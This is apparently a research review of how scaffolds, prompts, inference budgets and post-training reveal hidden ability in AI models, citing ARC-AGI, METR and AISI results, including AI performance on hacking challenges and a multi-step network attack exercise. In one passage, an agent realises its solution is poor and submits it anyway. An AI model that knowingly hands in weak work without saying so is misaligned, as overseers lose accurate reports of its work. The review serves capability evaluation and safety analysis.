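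The evidence that gains overlap is better for scaffolds. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which automatically improved scaffolds did not reliably beat repeated attempts or step-by-step refinement of an answer when every method had the same budget.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion*, had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite a model's scaffold, using earlier scores and logs to find faults. On a test of predicting criminal charges, the new scaffold raised a small model's single-attempt success rate by 25 percentage points, putting it 16 points ahead of a model with about six times as many parameters. But with 64 attempts at each task, the small model solved 56% at least once and the larger one 60%. About 21 of the 25 points came from tasks the small model could already solve some of the time.

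On hard questions that required looking things up, none of the 40 scaffolds from one search beat a larger model with the original scaffold. But on some individual questions, a better scaffold made a large difference. Asked who produced the film *Blow Out*, the original scaffold repeated the question in its second search and missed the relevant article in all 128 attempts. The improved one searched for a name it had just found and led to the right answer 122 times. So a small change can matter a lot when a model is missing a piece of information, even if the average gain is modest. Greater reliability could also matter for misuse, since an amateur may not be able to tell which of 64 answers is correct.

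### Gradual progress behind a pass mark

Some apparent jumps in AI ability come from how people measure it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each to reproduce an AI safety experiment in which two programs argue about which digit an image shows. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when most began to succeed. But the paper also listed 14 requirements for a correct program, and the number that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. By that measure, the progress was visible about three years earlier.

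The experiment covered a single task, and the improvement came from new models, so it does not show that elicitation gains arrive gradually. It also shows a risk in relying on partial scores, because some programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 were nearly right but had small errors, such as a missing minus sign, that made the two opponents cooperate. A scaffold that caught such a mistake could have turned a failure into a success without a better model.

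## How much a better scaffold or prompt adds to an unchanged model

The most direct evidence on hidden ability comes from experiments that keep a model's parameters fixed and change only the prompt or the scaffold. The gains range from nothing to about 80 percentage points. This may be because removing a handicap, such as a lack of memory, helps a lot, while refining a scaffold that already works adds little.

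### One sentence in a prompt

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed how much a single sentence in the prompt could add. They worked mainly with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They wrote "Let's think step by step" after each question, and the model continued with its working. They then gave the model the question and the working and asked for the final answer.

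On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, the score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Showing the model eight solved problems without working raised these scores only to 33.8% and 15.6%. When the eight examples included working, the scores were 93.0% and 48.7%. So most of the gain came from getting the model to write out its reasoning.

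A model that has to answer at once cannot write down its intermediate results. If that was what limited it, problems that need only one step should have gained little, and this is roughly what happened. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.0% on one set of simpler arithmetic problems and fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on another. It did not improve on common-sense questions.

Kojima and colleagues found that one apparent gain from step-by-step prompting nearly disappeared when they reworded the ordinary prompt. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% with the original prompt and 54.8% with step-by-step prompting. When they changed the phrase that asked for the final answer to "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without any step-by-step reasoning. The original phrase had probably failed to get answers in a form that the marking program could read. A reader who saw only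 the first two scores would have wrongly credited the model with 42 points of hidden reasoning ability.

The researchers also tried the sentence on Google's PaLM, and its GSM8K score rose from 12.5% to 43.0%. Having PaLM answer many times and taking its most common answer raised the score further, to 70.1%, so in this case the second method added to the gain from the first. The sentence should add much less to today's reasoning models.

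### Thousands of programs per puzzle

The AI researcher François Chollet published the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 5% on 100 puzzles that the organisers have kept unpublished and 9% on 400 public ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, got 43% and 42% on the same two sets with the same model.

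His scaffold prompted GPT-4o to write a Python program that would turn the first grid of each example into the second, instead of producing the finished grid directly. It did this 2,048 times per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Language models generate text partly at random, so the programs differed. The scaffold ran each program on the example grids and compared the results with the known answers. GPT-4o then tried to fix the most promising programs that failed. Finally, the scaffold ran the best-performing programs on the new grid.

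A rarely correct model can do well this way. If each program has a probability *p* of being right, and the attempts are independent, then for *k* programs:

*chance of at least one correct program = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If each program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, 2,048 programs give an 87% chance that at least one is. The scaffold then uses the example grids to look for it. This selection can go wrong because a program can reproduce every example and still fail on the new grid, as *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) points out. Suppose a square moves three cells to the right in each example and always ends up at the edge. "Move three cells" and "move to the edge" both fit, but they give different answers on a wider grid.

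The 38 points should not all be counted as ability hidden in GPT-4o. These puzzles suit trial and error so well that Chollet and colleagues put the best single entry based on brute-force search, with no language model, at 40%. Greenblatt's method also needed a lot of work on the prompts, and the comparison is between thousands of attempts and one. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), a small open-weight model that could try 6,000 programs likewise beat a single attempt by the much larger GPT-4.1.

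Greenblatt found that accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the number of programs doubled. Chollet and colleagues estimate that reaching 85% would take around 100 million programs per puzzle and cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. Going from 2,048 programs to 100 million takes nearly 16 doublings, so each doubling would add less than 3 points.

The scaffold brought a score of 43% forward by about six months at most. The contest opened in June 2024, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7% that December. The two results are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI had trained o3 partly on ARC puzzles. The earlier trend implied a much longer lead. Models' scores had risen from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and at that pace a gain of 38 points would have taken about 30 years.

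### Two settings in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs these tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so an AI has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the model took, squared. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for that level.

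The leading models scored below 1% at first. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed the low scores to faulty reasoning. In one example from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout.

In July, OpenAI examined games played by its newer GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the official scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two faults. The scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction,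 which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens.

Sol's score on the public games rose by 25 points to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9. Press reports often compare the 38.3% with 7.8%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* did, which makes the gain look nearly fivefold. But the 7.8% is Sol's score on ARC Prize's own leaderboard. The same article says Sol beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which is also a leaderboard score.

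The scoring rule also magnifies improvements. Because of the squaring, a model that finished the same levels with 41% fewer actions could multiply its score by 2.9. But Sol also got further in one game, finishing all six levels when no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that its model deserved a better score, but Chollet largely accepted the point. He objects to scaffolds built for the benchmark, but thinks general settings that any customer can switch on are fair if testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize had a good reason to distrust custom scaffolds. With a hand-made one, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so much of the skill came from the people who wrote the scaffold.

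ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already included the two settings. Sol could remember its reasoning in those products, so the ability was hidden only in the test.

ARC Prize now reports two scores. Its Standard scaffold is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer built, including retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for unpublished games, with the total cost of each run:

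| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) | 61.5 |

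The adapter helped most at low effort. More thinking each turn seems to have made up for some of the lost memory, although that doesn't explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Because the adapter's scores are close to 100%, they may understate the gap.

Headlines compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the different scaffolds. On the Standard scaffold, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol. Switching Astra to the adapter added another 37. The change of scaffold therefore accounts for a large part of the apparent jump, but most of it came from the new model.

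*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard scaffold. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score, 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable without naming the scaffold. This is probably an adapter score, because the figures beside it for the other two models match their adapter scores. If so, the adapter adds roughly 16 points to Fable, 30 to GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 to Gemini. Only the Standard scores still separate these models, because the adapter scores are now too close to 100%.

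### When the starting scaffold already works

In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into, with simple research scaffolds on its time-horizon tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop of actions and results. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, which has the model propose and rate several actions before carrying one out.

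METR checked how much chance could explain the differences by using bootstrap samples, which meant repeatedly drawing tasks at random from its results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests that Codex did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

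METR checked whether it had treated the products unfairly. It corrected the scores of some right answers that its software had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also worried that Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the time horizon. METR could not remove some other weaknesses. Its versions of the two scaffolds were still rough, and prompts that better discouraged giving up early might have helped moderately. The comparison also left out the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI made specially for Codex. METR doubts that this version would have more than doubled the time horizon, but even a doubling could equal about four months of progress. The test is therefore better evidence against a very large gain than against a modest one.

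Many software engineers found the result hard to believe. They had seen AI coding improve dramatically during 2025, and some gave Claude Code and Codex much of the credit. The usual reply to METR is that people use these products interactively, while METR's tasks leave the model to work alone. METR makes the same point.

Some of the failures METR saw support this reply. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work, although there was no user to answer. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. A person watching might have stopped it at step two. So the products could save an engineer a lot of time without lengthening the tasks that a model can finish by itself.

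Task length may matter too. Redwood's author saw the big gains from scaffolding on very large software projects, and many of METR's tasks would have been too short to show them.

### Comparisons across many scaffolds

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger differences in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several tests, often with more than one scaffold. In the strongest cases, a scaffold built for a particular test matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds in these cases cuts the cost by as much as roughly two years of falling prices. Many more people could then afford to use the model for the same tasks, but this doesn't necessarily mean it can do harder ones.

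The same scaffold could help one model and hurt another. On GAIA, a test of research and office-style questions, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialist one made some models cheaper and more accurate, and others worse. On a test of scientific programming, a scaffold that let models debug their own code helped all of them. After allowing for the test and the amount spent, Gundlach and colleagues found that differences between scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than differences between models did.

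The results depend heavily on the baseline, a general-purpose scaffold that makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search. The researchers say their results are relative to this scaffold, and that many alternatives would look amazing compared with a scaffold without tools. Some of the specialist scaffolds may also fit their own test too closely to be useful elsewhere. Claude Code did exceptionally well on one of the tests, which is compatible with METR's finding if ReAct is a better starting point than the general-purpose scaffold.

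*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment with five models and three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that had the model write a plan before a fresh prompt carried it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault in Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

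ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool and no text editor. Starace treats the comparison between the two planning scaffolds as the clean one because their tools were identical. For Opus, those two had almost the same estimated benefit, so the tools may account for much of the gap with ReAct. All the models also ran with reasoning switched off to save money. A scaffold that makes a model plan first could partly make up for the missing reasoning, so the gain might shrink with reasoning on.

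Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds. Within the Claude family, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The narrow range of coding scores for recent Claude models may therefore partly reflect how easy the test had become for them.

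Starace also cites a comparison in which better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 62.2%, well above the model's best result in the survey of coding agents. If the figures are comparable, better elicitation could close more than half of the gap to Claude Opus 4, rather than about a fifth.

### Does removing a handicap explain the large gains?

A handicap is easy to find after a score has gone up, so the explanation needs to predict more than the higher score. For step-by-step prompting, it correctly predicts that problems with several steps gain much more than problems with one. In ARC-AGI-3, a model that no longer has to work out the game every turn should use fewer tokens as well as play better, and Sol's token use did fall sharply. METR's result also fits, since ReAct and Triframe had no obvious handicap for Claude Code and Codex to remove.

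The GAIA experiment fits less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder questions with a separate plan and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater, even though both scaffolds had the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, did far worse on the easier questions with the separate plan than with either other scaffold. Perhaps a weak plan is worse than none, because the model that carries it out starts from a fresh prompt. The way a scaffold organises the work can change a score by 10 points or more, even when the scaffold isn't missing anything obvious.

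GPT-4o gained from having a way to check its programs, and Greenblatt's scores kept rising as he had it generate more of them. Removing a handicap, such as the lack of a check, would have given only a single gain, so his result needs a different explanation. This kind of search works only where checking an answer is easy and fairly reliable, as it was here.

For the dispute about overhangs, it matters whether the handicap was only in the test or also in the product customers were using. ARC-AGI-3 supports Alfour's warning that testers can miss a great deal. People who knew the test well read the models' reasoning and still blamed the models for the failures, before OpenAI showed how much two ordinary settings could improve Sol's results. But Sol's customers already had those settings. Step-by-step prompting (2022) and Greenblatt's search (2024) are better examples of what Alfour has in mind,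 because outsiders used them to get far more from a model that was already on sale. The nearest recent parallel is Redwood's work on very large software projects, where a model can run out of room to keep track of what it has done.

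## Whether more computation at run time brings smooth gains or steps

Letting a model work for longer is the simplest way to elicit more ability from it, because it requires no retraining or new scaffold. A dangerous ability could therefore become available as soon as someone decides to spend more on running the model. Whether this would look abrupt depends on how ability changes with spending.

### Longer attempts and more attempts

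People can use extra inference compute serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several separate ones. Parallel attempts raise the chance of success gradually. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a task in one attempt. By the formula that applied to Greenblatt's programs, it needs about 10 attempts for a 10% chance of solving it at least once, and about 230 for a 90% chance. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 22 times as much computation, and this ratio hardly changes for other tasks on which single attempts rarely succeed.

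Letting an attempt run longer can produce a sharper jump in success. If a model has to read a large program before it can find the flaw in it, a run that stops halfway through the program will fail, while one that stops shortly after the model finishes reading may nearly always succeed.

### What larger budgets added

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) presents capability curves, which plot a model's score against the inference compute it is allowed to use. The curves cover up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. The researchers ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five tests of software, maths, medicine and expert knowledge, and added AISI's earlier results on two hacking tests.

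The methods were deliberately simple. Every model in the new tests ran in the same ReAct loop, with a token limit well above the usual one. Compaction began once the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs it received a score for each answer, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the software had saved the answer. A run ended early if the model submitted nearly the same answer three times in a row.

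The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The last column compares one long attempt with ten shorter ones that share the same total budget. The ten count as a success if any of them is right.

| Test | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from splitting it into ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
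| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The two large gains from bigger budgets are uncertain. They varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so each problem is worth more than 8 percentage points. The gains in software were small partly because the usual budgets have become so large. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, raising the budget to 10 million improved results on the two software tests by about 25%.

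On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and a model can't check its answer to a medical question this way. But the plateau also depended on the method, since ten short attempts did far better than one long one, and resubmitting added about 14 points to the first answer's score. A patient could use little of this gain, because the researchers credited the best answer in each run, and on this test models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

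Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model resubmit answers added 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it was not. Much of the larger gain is therefore available only to someone who can already check the answers.

Testers who see a flat curve can also wrongly conclude that a model has reached its limit, when it could do better with a different method. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares several ways of using the same token budget on 15 hard coding tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens, taking the best of several separate attempts solved 80% of the tasks, while a loop in which the model revised its program after feedback solved 58%. With 20,000 tokens, the loop solved at least 97.8%, while separate attempts had levelled off well below that.

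Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that this was mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, and less because they needed fewer tokens. The newer models also gained less from parallel attempts than older models did. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

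### Hacking tasks

Hacking tests provide the strongest evidence that a modest token budget can hide a model's ability. On AISI's set of short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. AISI's longer exercise, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a practice network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

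The computation a task requires grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. According to AISI, a model uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, even if the model has the skill to finish them.

This helps explain why the time horizon of the best models, measured at an 80% success rate, rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI had estimated that horizons measured at the smaller budget double every 4.7 months. At that rate, the sevenfold rise, or 2.8 doublings, would equal about 13 months of progress.

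For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at a budget of 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons double every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, they double about every 3 months at the larger one, and the same 2.8 doublings equal only about 8 months of progress, which is still a large gain.

The effect may be somewhat smaller than it looks, though. AISI estimated the horizons from success rates in runs cut off at each token limit. METR points out that people and models may work differently when they know the limit in advance, so a long run cut off at 2.5 million tokens is not quite the same as a run planned for that limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) also gives a counterexample, in which one model gained almost nothing on Cybench, another hacking test, when its limit rose from 2.5 million to 5 million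 tokens. But that increase was much smaller than AISI's.

The ability to use very long runs is also fairly new. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the security company Irregular, found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Many earlier models lost track of the task or could not recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly added cost. A token limit that gave older models a fair score can therefore understate what newer models can do.

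### Smooth totals, uneven tasks

On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raises the average success rate by about the same number of percentage points. This suggests that elicitation gains arrive gradually, although success on individual tasks may still rise in sudden steps that the average smooths out.

Suppose a test has five tasks, and a model needs 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million tokens respectively to solve them. With a budget of 1 million tokens per task it scores 20%, and each doubling of the budget adds 20 points. On a logarithmic token scale, the score rises in regular increments, although each task goes from failure to success all at once. With a hundred tasks spread evenly over the same range of that scale, the score would look like a straight line.

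*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, found a less extreme version of this pattern in two agent tests. Successful runs on the same task tended to need similar numbers of tokens, so the success rate on that task followed an S-shaped curve, low at first, then rising steeply, then levelling off. *EdgeBench* (2026) gives independent support. Five models each made three 12-hour attempts at its 134 tasks, and the curves for single tasks differed widely, but their averages were smooth.

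The total can help testers forecast how many more tasks a larger compute budget will solve, but not which ones. That is a serious gap if only a few of the tasks are dangerous. Someone who wants to break into a particular kind of system needs the model to succeed at that task, and its average over a hundred others matters little to them.

New models make the problem harder because, as Jorgensen and colleagues found, it is hard to predict which new tasks they will be able to do. The full test takes five runs of up to 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks, but 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. A small test may therefore show testers that a model is stronger without showing them which new tasks it can do.

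### Ten steps in a row

Long tasks can also turn a modest improvement into a large one. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the model has the same chance at each:

*chance of completing the attack = (chance of completing one step)¹⁰*

Raising the model's success rate at each step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of completing the attack from 11% to 60%. Extra computation could produce this change if the model used it to check its work and caught three-quarters of its errors. Testers who recorded only completed attacks would see a rise of 49 percentage points, while testers who recorded each step would see a rise of 15.

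The same improvement in per-step reliability can matter much more when reliability is already high. The ten-step attack is still almost certain to fail if the success rate per step rises from 40% to 45%, but it is certain to succeed if the rate rises from 95% to 100%.

Real steps vary in difficulty and affect one another. Ududec's *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* uses a more general version in which the chance of completing each step can depend on how the earlier ones went. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes a different approximation, in which a long task is about as hard as its hardest part. If an AI completes a task half the time, a chain of equal, independent steps predicts 25% success on a task twice as long, while the hardest-part approximation predicts 33%. If that approximation holds, checking the routine steps would add little, and success would depend on whether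 extra computation helped with the hardest step.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have had a similar argument about training since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size.

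*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that scoring rules had created most of these leaps. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, it gets a whole answer of *L* digits right with probability of about *pᴸ*, which stays near zero until *p* is high. The same arithmetic applies to the ten-step attack. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that gave no partial credit. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

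Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports their view. On a test of knowledge questions, it found a tipping point even when performance was measured by the probability a model gave to the right answer. Scoring answers by the number of correct digits can also be too generous. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724, which gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

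There is now direct evidence that some steps are real. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked small language models of five sizes through training, with ten runs per size, each from a different random starting point. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs, and in some of the smallest models it never appeared. Each jump came when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to draw on. When the researchers copied these learned attention patterns into the version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

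The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, and the steps came from training, not from extra computation at run time. Still, the result is some evidence that not every jump in a single skill is an artifact of scoring.

### How far extra computation can go

If each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points, each gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. Going from 5 million to 50 million tokens helps as much as going from 50 million to 500 million. A logarithmic chart shows these two steps as equal, although the second takes ten times as many extra tokens. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, many people have misread such charts and become too excited by the results.

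In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested whether very long runs are worth the money. They gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into a space, where a program could score every version of a solution. They compared the agents' progress with the results expected from independent attempts. If 11 independent attempts are made in the same way, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of ten should beat the remaining one 10 times out of 11.

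At small budgets, several agents improved faster than this standard, but at the largest budgets all four improved more slowly, possibly because an agent commits to an approach early and becomes less able to abandon it. On one packing problem, the researchers predicted that splitting 100 million tokens across three sessions would work best. The three sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones, and their ratings imply that they would beat the long session about four times out of five. Unlike the agents, the best human contestants in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days improved faster as time went on.

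In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that METR's staff expected early models to plateau quickly on a set of difficult machine-learning research tasks. Single attempts did usually level off, but scores kept rising as the number of attempts grew. METR still does not know which kinds of task stop benefiting from more tokens.

Another way to measure the gain is by how much training it can replace. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the tokens that different models needed to score 70% on a set of hard science questions. One group needed about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with a tenth as much computation needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that ten times less training requires about 25 times more inference, but those two token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. Both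 figures are within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100, and close to the factor of 16 that Aschenbrenner took from the game of Hex.

If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, using 14 to 25 times more compute at run time is equivalent to about a year of progress. AISI's twentyfold increase in run-time compute on hacking tasks was equivalent to 8 to 13 months, so the two estimates roughly agree, although they concern very different tasks.

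Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns from run-time computation for models from every half-year studied, and scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens. Aschenbrenner's figure for 10,000 times more inference assumed no such plateau. But on most of the tests, newer models have tended to plateau at higher token counts, so extra tokens that would not have helped an older model may help a newer one.

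For reinforcement learning alone, the trade-off between training and inference could favour inference much more. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that it takes about 10,000 times more of this training to match 100 times more inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on little data.

Spending on run-time computation can rise without returns getting worse. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from taking on a larger task, which would also cost more if a person did it. Spending more on the same task eventually makes a model more expensive than a person, but models can keep taking on larger tasks as long as newer ones can handle them at a similar fraction of the human cost. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 consisted of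 models taking on larger tasks in this way, although its charts are illustrations that use invented data.

In AISI's result, the budget rose 20-fold and the time horizon 7-fold, so the computation spent for each hour of human work roughly tripled. It was still very cheap. In AISI's study with Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, far less than 14 hours of a security expert's time. Returns could become much worse at longer time horizons. Redwood thinks that even on tasks that are easy to check, doubling task length might eventually take eight times the computation.

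Human wages are also a weaker limit on spending for misuse than on spending for ordinary business, because a criminal who cannot find an expert willing to help might pay more to run a model than the expert would have charged.

### A gain that anyone can buy

The extra ability on hacking tasks was large, came from an unchanged model, and at $10 a run was cheap enough to count as an overhang. But how to get it was not much of a secret, because a customer only had to set a higher limit and use compaction, which is now a common feature. People who relied on scores from low-budget tests were the most likely to miss the gain. In this respect it resembles the two settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

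This makes it good evidence that tests can miss a great deal, but weak evidence that only companies know what their models can do. Companies may have more of an advantage when models use far more tokens. AISI cites a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing software, work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At the highest price AISI paid, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200. Many people could afford one such run but not hundreds across many tasks, so a large company could learn what its model does with that many tokens well before most outsiders.

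Falling prices shorten that lead. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad set of tests falls about 73-fold a year, though the rate varies widely. At that pace, work that costs $1,200 now would cost about $16 in a year, which fits the gradual view. But outsiders could foresee a new ability only if someone had paid for the expensive runs, tested the dangerous task itself and published the result.

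## Whether further training reveals old ability or creates new ability

Post-training changes a model's parameters, unlike prompts, scaffolds and extra run-time computation. If post-training only brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining, the number of hidden abilities is limited. Fewer remain hidden as developers train harder, and the number grows again only when they build a better base model. If post-training can create abilities, a jump in scores may reflect a new ability that better testing of the earlier model would not have revealed.

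### The jump to reasoning models

The best-known jump from post-training came with the first reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a maths exam for the strongest American high-school students. OpenAI's o1, announced that September and released in full in December, solved 74%, or 83% when it answered each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* described earlier improvements on the original GPT-4 as incremental and called o1-preview, the early version available in September, easily the biggest jump in reasoning since that model. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* contrasts the large gains on the AIME with only modest scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

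These scores do not isolate the effect of training, because o1 also thought for much longer before answering. For early Claude reasoning models, Epoch AI estimated that training and longer thinking contributed about equally.

The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in early 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Academic groups began trying similar training on open-weight base models, which they could test before and after the training. They used reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems whose answers a program could check.

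### Counting rare successes

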